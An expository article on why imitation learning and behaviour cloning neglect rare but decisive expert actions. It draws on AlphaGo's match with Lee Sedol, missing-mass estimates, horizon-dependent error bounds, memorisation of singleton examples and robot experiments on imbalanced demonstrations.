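# Why imitation learning misses rare but decisive expert actions

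## What it means for an expert action to be rare and decisive

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns to act by copying experts. Engineers collect records of experts playing chess, driving cars or controlling robot arms, and train the model to do the same in similar situations. The model learns the experts' most common actions best. Some of the actions that win a game or prevent a crash appear only a few times in the records, or never, so a model can miss them and still imitate the experts well on average.

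### Moves 37 and 78

The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19×19 grid and compete for territory. In March 2016 Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles, played five games in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind. Lee lost the first three games and was losing the fourth when he played move 78, a white stone wedged into the centre of the board. AlphaGo replied badly, never recovered and resigned, giving Lee his only win of the match.

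After the match, Google estimated from its data that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. It gave the same estimate for AlphaGo's move 37 in game two. Demis Hassabis (2026), who led the team that designed AlphaGo, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators first thought move 37 was a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

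A program that faithfully copied human players and did nothing else would have chosen AlphaGo's move 37 in game two about once in 10,000 tries, and Lee Sedol's move 78 in game four about as often. AlphaGo could find move 37 because it had also trained against itself and searched ahead before choosing. Because AlphaGo did more than imitate, its loss in game four is not a clean test of imitation learning. But the match does provide two moves that a model of human play rated almost equally unlikely, and each changed the course of a game.

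The 1 in 10,000 figure is a model's estimate. Go has about 10^170 possible board positions, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, and the one Lee faced had almost certainly never occurred before, so there were no earlier games from which to count how often players chose the move. Even if all 160,000 or so human games in AlphaGo's training records had passed through that exact position, a 1 in 10,000 move would have appeared only about 16 times. The estimate has to come from a network trained on many roughly similar positions, which spreads its probability over the legal moves. One can check such low probabilities in bulk by gathering every move that the network rated near 1 in 10,000 and counting how many of them people played. The estimates may be accurate across the whole collection and still be far wrong for one strange position.

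### Learning from demonstrations

Imitation learning uses demonstrations to train a policy. A demonstration is a recorded pair of a situation and the action an expert took in it, or a sequence of such pairs. A policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that gives a probability to each possible action in a situation. In Go, the situation is the board and the actions are the legal moves. In driving, the situation might be a camera image and the action a steering angle.

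Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to turn expert demonstrations into a policy. It uses ordinary supervised learning, the technique that also teaches a network to label photographs. The policy predicts an action for a recorded situation, and training repeatedly adjusts it to bring its predictions closer to what the expert did. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, break the procedure into four steps. The engineer collects the demonstrations, picks a form for the policy, picks a loss (a penalty for disagreeing with the expert), and tunes the policy's parameters to minimise the loss over the demonstrations. The engineer assumes that whatever the expert did was good, so the method needs no score or reward.

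The usual penalty where a policy outputs probabilities is log loss. If the expert took action u in situation x, and the policy π gave that action the probability π(u | x), the penalty is

−log π(u | x).

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.11 if the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 9.2 if it gave 1 in 10,000. The penalty is therefore large on an example where the policy gave the expert's action a very low probability. But it depends only on that probability, so it is the same whether the action won the game or made no difference.

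Training treats each decision separately, but a game or a drive is a sequence of decisions. The number of decisions in one such episode is called the horizon. Game four lasted 180 moves, so each player's horizon was 90. Robots make decisions much faster. Gammelli and colleagues describe a drone whose trajectory planner updates about ten times a second, and at that rate a ten-minute flight has a horizon of 6,000.

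A long horizon matters because a policy's errors affect the situations it faces later. A careful driver leaves thousands of records of driving in the middle of the lane and almost none of driving with two wheels on the shoulder. If a policy cloned from those records steers slightly wide, the car is closer to the edge than the expert's car ever was, and the records contain little or nothing about how to get back. The next steering error is likely to be larger, which takes the car even further from the data. Gammelli and colleagues call this mismatch between training and use covariate shift, and warn that it can lead to catastrophic failure. A policy that errs on 1% of its decisions, independently each time, has a 63% chance of at least one error in 100 decisions. Theorists have proved bounds on how the accumulated error can grow with the horizon.

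A situation that is rare in the demonstrations may be common for the learner. The demonstrations rarely show the car on the shoulder of the road because the expert drives well, but a mediocre learner may end up there often.

### Three kinds of rarity

An expert action can be rare because the situation for it seldom arises, or because few experts choose it when the situation does arise. These two kinds of rarity look different in the data.

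A *rare situation with an obvious answer* is one that almost never comes up, but in which almost any expert would do the same thing. For example, when a mattress falls off the lorry ahead, every competent driver brakes. The learner has trouble because it has too few examples, though the ones it has show the same action.

A *minority action* is one that few experts choose in a kind of situation that is common in the records. For example, nearly every chess player who reaches a certain ordinary-looking position recaptures a piece at once, but one in a hundred instead makes a quiet move that wins.

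An action can also be rare in both ways, when the situation is unusual and most experts who face it do something else.

Some invented numbers show how far apart these cases lie. Suppose that an archive holds one million recorded decisions.

| Case | Share of decisions in which the situation arises | Share of experts who choose the action | Records of the action | Records of another action in the same situation |
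|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare situation, obvious answer | 0.1% | 100% | 1,000 | 0 |
| Minority action | 10% | 1% | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| Rare in both ways | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 990 |

Braking for the mattress and playing the quiet chess move each leave 1,000 records, so by count they are equally rare. For the mattress, a learner needs only to detect the 1,000 records of braking and generalise from them. The 1,000 records of the quiet move, however, sit among 99,000 records of the recapture, so a policy that fits this archive perfectly will give the quiet move a probability of 1%. Doubling the archive would double the examples of braking but leave the quiet move at 1%. An action that is rare in both ways has few records and is also outnumbered by a more common alternative, with ten records against 990.

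Whether move 78 counts as a rare case or a minority action depends on how finely one groups positions. The exact position was new, as nearly every middle-game position in Go is, and by that standard every move after the opening is a rare case. If positions are grouped by type, this was a fairly familiar one, a crowded fight in the centre with one side behind and looking for complications, and Lee's move was a minority action. The choice of grouping is a matter of judgement, since no level of detail is uniquely correct. A neural network in effect groups positions by the features it has learned to use, responding similarly to those that share them.

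### What makes an action decisive

How much an action matters is a separate question from how often it occurs. The relevant quantity is the action-value, written Q(x, u): the expected outcome if the player takes action u in situation x and play continues well afterwards. In a board game the outcome can simply be the chance of winning. An action is decisive when its action-value is far above that of the available alternatives, that is, when the gap

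Q(x, u) − (the highest Q among the other available actions)

is large. How large is a matter of choice, and depends on what is at stake. A gap of a few points of winning probability might count in a world championship and be beneath notice in a club game.

The gap should be measured against the best alternative. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, more often uses the *advantage*, which Gammelli and colleagues define as Q(x, u) minus the value of the situation as a whole, roughly the value of an average action there. A decisive action and one that isn't decisive can have the same advantage. Suppose the four moves in one position have winning chances of 70%, 70%, 10% and 10%, and the four in another have 70%, 30%, 30% and 30%. If the comparison policy picks evenly among the four, the average is 40% in both positions and the best move has an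 advantage of 30 points in both. In the first position, a learner that misses the expert's move may well pick the other good one and lose nothing. In the second, the expert's move is decisive because any other move lowers the chance of winning by 40 points.

The gap does not depend on how often the situation occurs or how popular the action is. Stopping at a red light is decisive, and nearly every driver does it thousands of times. An obscure opening move that one chess player in a thousand prefers may be exactly as good as the popular one, in which case a learner can ignore it without doing any worse. Rare actions deserve special attention only when they are also decisive, and a list of the rarest actions in an archive would also include many that are merely eccentric or mistaken.

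Move 78 shows a problem with the phrase "play continues well afterwards", because Lee won the game but the move may not have been good against the best reply. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), a review from a Go software vendor, found that KataGo, a later Go program, would have kept a comfortable lead for black after it. In AFP's *Go Grandmaster Retires, Says Computers ‘Cannot Be Defeated’*, Lee himself attributes the win to a bug in AlphaGo's response to his "tricky" play. A forum post by wineandgolover, *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, is weaker evidence. It reports second-hand that DeepMind's Aja Huang said, a few months after the match, that the program now found the correct response to the same position.

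If KataGo's analysis is right, white was losing both before and after move 78, and the move would probably have made little difference against a perfect opponent. Against the AlphaGo of March 2016, it decided the game. Whether an action is decisive therefore depends on the opponent, or in driving on how the other cars behave. It also depends on the skill of the player who must follow the action up. For example, a learner gains little by copying a sacrifice if it then misplays the attack.

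On the same reading, the strongest candidate for a decisive action in game four is black's correct answer at move 79, which AlphaGo missed. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis's explanation that AlphaGo's value network, which predicts the winner, stood at around 70% at move 79 and "then dived on move 87". A definition can use exact action-values, but in practice they have to be estimated, and here a drop in the estimate would have flagged the critical moment eight moves late.

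### Two policies compared

Because how often a decision occurs is separate from how much it matters, one policy can match an expert more often than another and still miss every decisive action. Suppose that 0.5% of an expert's decisions are decisive and the rest are routine. Policy A matches the expert on 60% of the routine decisions and on every decisive one. Policy B matches on 61% of the routine decisions and on none of the decisive ones. Policy B has the higher overall match rate, at 60.7% compared with 60.2% for Policy A.

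Their overall agreement with the expert is

A: 0.995 × 60% + 0.005 × 100% = 60.2%

B: 0.995 × 61% + 0.005 × 0% = 60.7%

An engineer who compares the two by how often they predict the expert's action, the natural measure after behaviour cloning, will choose B because it scores higher.

If each side makes 40 decisions in a game and decisive choices fall independently, the chance that a game contains at least one is 1 − 0.995^40, or about 18%. B misses every decisive choice. In a game as long as Lee's fourth, with 90 decisions a side, the chance rises to about 36%. In real games, decisive choices tend to cluster because a sharp fight produces several in a row, so fewer games would be affected, but the damage in each would be greater.

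B's better routine play also has some value. Over 1,000 games of 40 decisions each, there are 39,800 routine decisions and 200 decisive ones. A misses 398 more of the routine decisions than B does, and B misses all 200 of the decisive ones. If the harms simply add up, A is the better player as long as missing a decisive choice does more than about twice as much harm as missing a routine one. That threshold is very low, because many routine mismatches do no harm when the policy picks another move of equal value, while a missed decisive choice can lose the game.

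## How many examples a rare case needs

A policy can miss a decisive action simply because the demonstrations contain too few examples of the situation, or none at all. Suppose that a case turns up with frequency p and that an engineer collects n independent records. Each record misses the case with probability 1 − p, so the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − p)^n.

If a case occurs in 1 of every 10,000 records on average, a dataset of 10,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no examples of it. A 95% chance of at least one example requires about 30,000 records. As a rule of thumb, a case with frequency p requires 3/p records for that 95% chance.

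A single instance may not be enough to learn from, and asking for ten raises the requirement about fivefold.

| Frequency of the case | Chance that 10,000 records miss it | Records for a 95% chance of one instance | Records for a 95% chance of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% | 3,000 | 15,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 30,000 | 157,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 300,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99% | 3 million | 16 million |

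These figures assume that the records are independent, but records from demonstrations rarely are. If a driver spends five seconds braking for a mattress, a system that records ten frames a second stores 50 records of one event. For conditions that last a whole drive, such as snow, the relevant n is the number of drives, so a million frames from 500 drives give only 500 chances of catching a snowstorm.

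### Missing mass

Nobody knows p for a case that has never come up, but it is possible to estimate the missing mass, which is the total probability of all situations that do not appear in the training data. It can be large even when each missing situation has a negligible probability. Suppose there are 1,000 types of road hazard and each arises in 1 of every 10,000 decisions. A training set of 10,000 decisions will miss about 368 of the types, which together make up 3.7% of future decisions.

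The Good-Turing estimate, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953, can be computed from the records alone. It divides the number of singletons (types that appear exactly once) by the sample size. Suppose an engineer sorts 200 hazards by type and finds 120 cars cutting in, 50 pedestrians stepping out, 16 pieces of debris, 4 animals, and 10 other types that appear once each. The estimated missing mass is 10/200, so about 5% of future hazards will be of a type the archive lacks.

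This works because a singleton is the only kind of record whose type does not appear among the other 199. The share of singletons is therefore the share of records that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others, and the next record should be new about as often.

The estimate gives only a total, so it can't be used to identify which hazards are missing or whether a mistake in them would matter. It also depends on how finely one groups situations, as does whether move 78 was a rare case. If every exact Go position counts as its own type, the missing mass is close to 100%, which doesn't help in deciding how much data to collect.

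### From unseen situations to lost reward

In a game or a drive, one unfamiliar decision can spoil everything that follows it. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, calculated how much reward a learner can lose this way. They assume a finite set of |S| possible states and episodes of H decisions, each earning a reward between 0 and 1, for a maximum of H per episode. In the simplest version, the expert always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. The learner receives N demonstrations, each a full episode. It copies the expert's action if a demonstration reached the same state at the same step, and otherwise it may take any action.

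Consider one step of the episode, and one state that the expert reaches at that step with probability p. The state adds p to the missing mass if all N demonstrations miss it, so its expected contribution is

p(1 − p)^N.

A state's expected contribution to the missing mass, p(1 − p)^N, is largest when p is 1/(N + 1), where it is just under 0.37/N. A more common state is probably in the data already, and a rarer one seldom comes up. With |S| states, the expected missing mass at a given step is therefore at most about 0.37|S|/N. Rajaraman and colleagues use a slightly looser constant, 4/9.

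An episode has H steps, so the chance that it reaches an unseen state at any of them is at most (4/9)|S|H/N. Until that happens, the learner does exactly what the expert would do. Afterwards it may earn nothing for the rest of the episode, which costs at most H. Multiplying the chance by the cost gives an expected loss of at most

(4/9)|S|H²/N.

The number of demonstrations needed grows with the square of the horizon, H, because a longer task gives the learner more chances to meet an unfamiliar state and more reward left to lose when it does. With 1,000 states and a horizon of 100, the learner needs about 4.4 million demonstrations to guarantee an average loss of no more than 1 point out of 100. If the horizon doubles, it needs four times as many to keep the loss at 1 point.

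No algorithm can remove the H² in every environment. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that for any learner there is some environment in which it loses on the order of |S|H²/N (or H, if that is smaller). In their environment, the expert's action always leads to a newly drawn random state, and any other action leads to a dead end with no more reward. Nearly all the states have a probability of 1/(N + 1), which maximizes the expected loss from states missing from the demonstrations.

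This lower bound still holds when the learner can query the expert. Suppose the learner plays N practice episodes and may ask for the right action at every step. If it ignores the advice, it lands in the dead end and learns nothing more in that episode. Its best plan is to follow the advice, which produces the same data as N ordinary demonstrations. Expert queries may be more useful on most roads, where a driver who drifts onto the shoulder can steer back.

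Knowing how the environment responds to each action helps. With that knowledge and the same kind of expert, Rajaraman and colleagues' algorithm loses at most on the order of |S|H^1.5/N. At a horizon of 100, this is about ten times smaller than the bound without that knowledge, ignoring constants.

### When a long horizon costs nothing extra

The H² bound is discouraging for anyone who wants to clone a policy for long episodes, but it depends on assumptions that most practical systems don't share. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed behaviour cloning with log loss for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. They proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's loss of reward is at most

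8R log(2|Π|/δ)/N.

R is the most reward an episode can yield, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies the learner chooses from. The horizon H doesn't appear in the formula.

The proof treats each episode as a unit. The log losses in an episode add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy would have made that whole series of choices, so training with log loss fits whole episodes. If the learner and the expert start from the same place and get the same random outcomes, they follow the same path until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere in an episode is therefore the same whichever of them is in control. The learner loses nothing in an episode without a disagreement and at most R in an episode with one. That limit already covers everything that happens after the first mistake, so drifting away from the data adds no further penalty.

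This doesn't contradict the H² lower bound, because H can still enter through R and |Π|. Rajaraman and colleagues allow up to one point of reward per step, so R equals H. They also let the expert follow a different rule at every step, so the learner has H separate rules to learn and log|Π| grows in proportion to H. The product of R and log|Π| therefore grows as H². But most neural-network policies use the same parameters at every step, and a game that ends in a win or a loss has an R of 1 however long it lasts. When both conditions hold, neither R nor log|Π| grows with H.

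For example, take 1,000 states, two actions, one rule for the whole game and a reward of 1 for winning. The formula then requires about 560,000 games to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the learner wins at most 1 percentage point less often than the expert. The figure is the same whether games last 100 moves or 1,000.

Rare situations still matter, because log|Π| grows with the number of states whose correct actions the learner can't infer from other states. The result removes the added penalty for long episodes, but not the error from cases the learner hasn't seen. The analysis also assumes that the candidate policies include the expert's. A network too small to represent the expert's policy breaks this assumption, and training it on more games doesn't fix that.

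Experts who vary their choices are harder to learn from. Foster and colleagues' bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√N for these experts instead of 1/N, so halving the loss can take four times as much data instead of twice as much.

Foster and colleagues also ran experiments, cloning policies for a simulated walking robot at horizons from 50 to 500 steps and for the Atari game BeamRider at horizons from 50 to 300. They rescaled rewards so that episodes of different lengths were comparable. For a given number of demonstrations, the loss did not grow with the horizon for the walker and fell slightly for BeamRider.

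### Continuous actions

Unlike a chess policy, which can choose the expert's exact move, a steering policy will almost never output the expert's exact angle. By the measure above, it therefore disagrees with the expert at the first step, and the bound becomes useless. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that changing the measure does not remove the difficulty. In some systems, a learner with a small error on the expert's data makes a larger error in use, by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. For instance, an error that grows by 5% a step is about 130 times larger after 100 steps and 17,000 times larger after 200.

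These systems are surprisingly well-behaved. Their dynamics are stable, so the effect of a small push dies away quickly, and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. The proof uses two such systems, each with its own expert. The learner can't tell from its demonstrations which system it is in. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Any smooth, deterministic policy that does imitate an expert must therefore destabilise one of the two systems, and small errors in that system then compound.

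Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a system of this kind. Standard behaviour cloning drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually refining random noise, drifted less, and it improved further when it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Applying no control at all led to larger errors at first but eventually outperformed every learned policy.

The theorem applies only to policies that are smooth, look only at the current state and use at most a fixed amount of randomness, so chunking and diffusion can fall outside it. Ordinary cloning also works if the expert's demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. But if the system is unstable to begin with, in some cases no method that learns from demonstrations alone works.

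The theorem also does not establish how common such systems are. The simulated walker in the experiments by Foster and colleagues had continuous actions too, but it showed no penalty for longer horizons. For a robotics engineer, collecting examples of states slightly off the expert's path may be more useful than collecting additional perfect runs, even if nothing dramatic happens in those states.

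### Why a learner should memorise singletons

A rare situation may appear in the records only once, and that one example could be a fluke. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) nevertheless shows that ignoring such examples can make a learner less accurate on new cases when the data have a long tail, meaning that many rare types together make up a large share of all cases.

Feldman models the data as a mixture of types, such as pictures of birds divided by species, pose and background. The learner doesn't know in advance how common each type is, and it often can't predict the label for a type until it has seen an example. In imitation learning, the label would be the expert's action. With n examples, a simplified form of the theorem is

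expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of singletons that the learner gets wrong).

The factor τ₁ is the expected frequency of a type, given that it appeared exactly once in the sample. If that frequency is around 1/n, each of these single examples, or singletons, that the learner fails to fit raises its error on new cases by about 1/n. This is tiny for one singleton but adds up over thousands. Feldman works through an example with 50,000 types and 50,000 samples, in which the i-th most common type has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are singletons, and τ₁ is 0.47/n. The best achievable error rate is roughly 15% with ten classes, and a learner that doesn't fit the singletons has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

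The learner has to *memorise* these labels, meaning it predicts a label correctly if the example is in its training data, and probably wouldn't if trained without it.

Some singletons aren't worth memorising. Suppose an archive of 10,000 records draws on 100 types that each have a frequency of 1 in 10,000, another 10,000 types that each have a frequency of 1 in a million, and otherwise only common types. On average, the archive will contain about 37 singletons from the first group and 99 from the second. Fitting one of the 37 helps with 1 in 10,000 future cases, while fitting one of the 99 helps with only 1 in a million, which is practically worthless. Since each has appeared once, the learner can't tell the two groups apart by counting, so it has to fit all 136 to be sure of fitting the 37.

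Mislabelled examples cause the same problem. Hundreds of correct records can outweigh an expert's slip in a common situation, but if the situation occurs only once, there are no other records to correct the error. A grandmaster's winning sacrifice and mouse slip in an online game could each leave a single record, and a learner that sees only the positions and the moves can't tell which to copy. Feldman proved that memorising is still the right policy as long as the recorded label is more likely to be correct than any alternative, although the benefit shrinks as that margin narrows.

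The theorem applies to a learner with no other information. A chess engine or a second grandmaster could identify the mouse slip in moments. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticize current methods for treating unusual but valid examples the same way as errors. They suggest signs that may help distinguish the two, such as whether several independently trained models agree on the example. If these signs are reliable, a learner could use them to keep more sacrifices and fewer slips.

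### Do real networks depend on single examples?

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested Feldman's abstract model on real image datasets. Removing each training image in turn and retraining the network to see which predictions change would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each on a random 70% of the images. Any given image was in the training data of some networks and missing from that of others. Comparing the two groups shows how much training on an image helps a network classify that same image and each image in the test set.

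About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3, meaning that the network was at least 30 percentage points more likely to label the image correctly if it had trained on it. Removing all of these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. The memorised images therefore contributed more to test accuracy than randomly chosen ones, even though they included outliers and mislabelled pictures.

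Feldman and Zhang then looked for pairs in which a memorised training image, meaning one with a memorisation score of at least 0.25, raised the chance of classifying a test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. For 1,298 of those test images, only one training image had an effect of that size. In most pairs, the two images looked obviously alike.

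The experiment supports the theory's main prediction, that some correct answers depend on a single training example. It also suggests that such cases are a small minority, at least in ImageNet and at these thresholds. But as with the two policies compared earlier, a small share of decisions can have a large effect on results.

### Facts that appear only once

Language models show what happens when a learner has nothing to generalise from. They learn to predict text written by people, usually with log loss, and a fact such as an obscure person's birthday can't be worked out from other birthdays. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses the Good-Turing estimate to show that models will make up such facts at a rate close to the share that appear only once in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result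 to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, we should expect a model with no further training to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

As before, singletons indicate the missing mass, which here is how many birthdays are absent from the training data. A model that answers questions about those birthdays can only guess. The lower bound on the error rate is the singleton share minus three corrections. One, for lucky guesses, is about half a percentage point when there are 364 wrong dates. Another, for chance in the sample, is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples. With a singleton share of 20%, these two corrections reduce the guaranteed error rate to about 8% for a million examples and about 18% for 100 million.

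The remaining correction is for miscalibration, the mismatch between a model's probabilities and how often its answers are right. Training with log loss tends to keep this mismatch small. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran controlled simulations and found that the rate of made-up facts rose roughly in line with the share of facts seen once. Giving extra weight to 312 examples, about 6% of the training text, halved the rate of made-up facts in some cases but made the model less well calibrated.

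A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues emphasise that their bound applies to models that have only been pretrained, and that later training can teach a model to decline when it is uncertain. A policy that controls a car needs an equivalent, such as slowing down or handing control to a person. Chess has no equivalent, because the player has to move.

### Rare cases made of familiar parts

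Birthdays are an extreme example, because knowing a million of them doesn't help predict the next one. The |S| in the bound of Rajaraman and colleagues rests on the same assumption, that seeing the expert act in one state reveals nothing about any other. In most driving or chess situations, the expert's actions elsewhere do reveal something. A driving policy's training data may contain no mattress on the road, but it does contain cars braking for boxes, branches and dogs. Suppose that mattresses appear in 1 of every 100,000 records and obstacles of all kinds in 1 of every 1,000. If the policy treats the mattress as an obstacle, the number of records needed for a 95% chance of one relevant example falls from about 300,000 to about 3,000.

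A single example of a rare feature can also help a model with new combinations of features. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies a model that adds up the effects of separate features, some of them very rare. If a rare feature appears once, alongside features whose effects the model has already learned well, subtracting those effects leaves the effect of the rare one. The model can then handle two rare features together, even though no training example contains both.

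One experiment tested the idea on small neural networks that predicted the sum of the numbers represented by three images. Most of the images were handwritten digits, but the training data also included ten unfamiliar characters, each of which had a value from 0 to 9 and appeared exactly once. At test time, two of these characters appeared together. A network that processed the three images separately and added up the results had a test loss of 0.18 if it had memorised its training data, and 2.87 if a strong penalty on large parameters had prevented memorisation. A network that mixed the three images together from its first layer had a loss of about 23 in both cases.

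The results come from small networks, and the test reused the same drawings of the ten characters, so the networks only had to recognise images they had already seen. But the results show that the number of examples a rare case needs depends on the learner as well as the data. Given the same examples, the network that kept the images separate could combine two characters after seeing each of them once, while the network that mixed them could not.

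A rare case needs fewer examples only if its familiar parts suggest the right action. An empty plastic bag blowing across the road looks like an obstacle, but braking hard for it on a motorway may be more dangerous than driving through it. Similarly, what the learner knows about similar chess positions favours other moves over the quiet winning one. The learner may then need more examples than it would for a position that looked entirely new.

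## Why training on average error neglects rare actions

A policy can fail to learn a rare action even when its training data contain hundreds of examples of it. Behaviour cloning minimises the average loss over all records, and an action that makes up a small share of them has little effect on that average. Whether this causes mistakes depends on the policy, its inputs and how long it trains.

### How an average hides a behaviour

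Suppose an engineer sorts driving records by behaviour, such as keeping in lane, turning at a junction and braking for a hazard. Let ρᵢ be the share of records that show behaviour i, and Lᵢ the policy's average loss on those records. The average loss over the whole dataset is then

L = ρ₁L₁ + ρ₂L₂ + … + ρₖLₖ.

Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey (2025), in *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets*, derive this formula by regrouping the terms of the cloning loss. They assume that each behaviour occurs in its own set of situations, so their analysis covers braking for a mattress but not the quiet chess move, which is an alternative to the recapture in the same situation.

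Since none of the losses is negative, no single term can exceed the total. This gives

Lᵢ ≤ L/ρᵢ.

In the invented archive, one in every thousand records showed braking for a mattress. If the average training loss is 0.01, the loss on those records can be as high as 10. With log loss, that means the policy gives braking a probability of about 1 in 22,000. If it predicts everything else perfectly, its average loss is about the same as that of a policy that always gives the expert's action a probability of 99%.

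Most policies will do better than this worst case, but training only weakly corrects even milder errors. If a policy gives braking a probability of 50%, its loss on that behaviour is 0.69, which adds only 0.0007 to the average. An engineer watching the training curve is unlikely to notice such a small difference.

Parekh and colleagues measure each Lᵢ by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the log loss minus the part that comes from the expert's own unpredictability. Engineers usually monitor the full log loss. When experts vary their routine choices, the log loss can be far larger than 0.01 even for a perfect policy, so a failure on a rare behaviour is even harder to detect.

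### One number for two actions

The effect of the shares is easiest to see in a policy with a single adjustable number, a, which it outputs in every situation. Suppose the expert steers left, recorded as −1, in 95% of the examples and right, recorded as +1, in the other 5%. The average squared error is

0.95(a + 1)² + 0.05(a − 1)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

a = 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × (+1) = −0.9.

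The fitted action is almost exactly right for the common left turns but steers the wrong way on the rare right turns. Its squared error is 0.01 on left turns and 3.61 on right turns, for an average of 0.19. A policy that ignored the right turns, which make up 5% of the examples, and always output −1 would average 0.20, only 0.01 more.

Parekh and colleagues prove a more general version for a policy that multiplies the state by one fitted number. If each behaviour needs a different multiplier, and the states have the same average size across behaviours, the fitted multiplier is the average of the separate ones, weighted by each behaviour's share of the data.

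Even if we collected equal numbers of left and right turns, the one-number policy would output 0 and drive straight ahead, which is wrong in both cases. The policy needs some way to respond differently to the two situations.

### When a policy can fit both

Now suppose the policy has one more number, b, and outputs a + bx, where the input x is 1 when the road calls for a right turn and 0 otherwise. With a = −1 and b = 2, it reproduces every example exactly, whether right turns make up 5% of the data or one in a million, as long as there is at least one. A weighted sum of losses is zero only if every loss with a positive weight is zero, so the share of right turns doesn't affect the perfect solution.

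With millions of adjustable parameters or more, many neural networks can in principle fit both common and rare behaviours. Imbalance between the two does harm when something prevents the network from fitting both.

Rare actions can be neglected because behaviours share parameters. If a network is too small to fit everything, an adjustment that improves its response to hazards may make lane-keeping slightly worse. If hazards make up one thousandth of the training data, an adjustment that lowers their loss by 1 reduces the average loss only if it raises the loss on everything else by less than about 0.001.

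Noisy inputs have a similar effect, even in a network of unlimited size. Suppose that the signal x is wrong 10% of the time in either direction. If right turns make up 5% of the data, only 32% of the examples with x = 1 are right turns. The action that minimises squared error for those examples is −0.36, so the policy steers left even when the signal indicates a right turn. If the two turns were equally common, the same signal would produce an action of +0.8.

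Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, found this pattern in a robot policy. They placed one object on each side of a container and trained the policy to pick up whichever object the instruction named. The common task had between 1 and 20 times as many demonstrations as the rare one. As this ratio rose, the policy leaned further towards the common object when given the rare instruction. Masking the task-relevant parts of the image increased this bias. Swapping which object was common reversed it, so the robot did not simply favour one side. However, they raised the ratio by removing demonstrations of the rare task, so the trend reflects both the rare task's smaller share of the data and its smaller number of examples.

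Limited training is the remaining obstacle. Plain gradient descent repeatedly adjusts each parameter in the direction that lowers the average loss, and each behaviour's contribution to an adjustment is scaled by its share of the training data. Even if two behaviours are equally hard and use entirely separate parameters, one with a 5% share needs 19 times as many steps as one with a 95% share to reach the same loss. For a behaviour with a 0.1% share, the factor is about 1,000. Optimisers that rescale the step for each parameter can narrow this gap. But an engineer who stops training when the average loss levels off may stop before the policy has finished learning the rare behaviour.

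### Robot experiments on imbalanced data

Parekh and colleagues tested the effect of imbalanced data using CALVIN, a simulator in which a robot arm manipulates objects on a desk. In one task, the arm had to pick up a red block from the left, middle or right of the desk. In the other, it had to open a drawer if a light bulb was on and move a slider if the bulb was off. They compared balanced datasets with datasets of the same total size in which one behaviour was under-represented.

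| Task | Balanced demonstrations | Imbalanced demonstrations | Share of the rarer behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up the block | 21, 21, 21 | 9, 27, 27 | Falls from 33% to 14% |
| Drawer or slider | 15, 15 | 10, 20 | Falls from 50% to 33% |

The researchers made each behaviour the rarer one in turn and repeated the training and testing ten times for each dataset. Success on the rarer behaviour fell in all five comparisons. The drop was between 2.3 and 2.9 times its standard error for the three block positions, 3.7 times for the slider and 6.7 times for the drawer. These imbalances are mild compared with one in a thousand, but they still caused drops too large to put down to chance.

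The rarer behaviour had both fewer demonstrations and a smaller share of the data, so either could explain the result. To separate the two, Parekh and colleagues repeated the existing demonstrations of the rarer behaviour until all behaviours had equal shares. According to the paper's text, the resulting policies did about as well as ones trained on truly balanced data in four of the five cases. The exception was the block on the right, where a switch often blocked the arm's path and repeating a few demonstrations may have led to overfitting.

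This would suggest that the share was most of the problem. But the caption to the same results describes the comparison policies as trained on imbalanced data. If the caption is correct, repeating the demonstrations made little difference in four cases and worsened the fifth.

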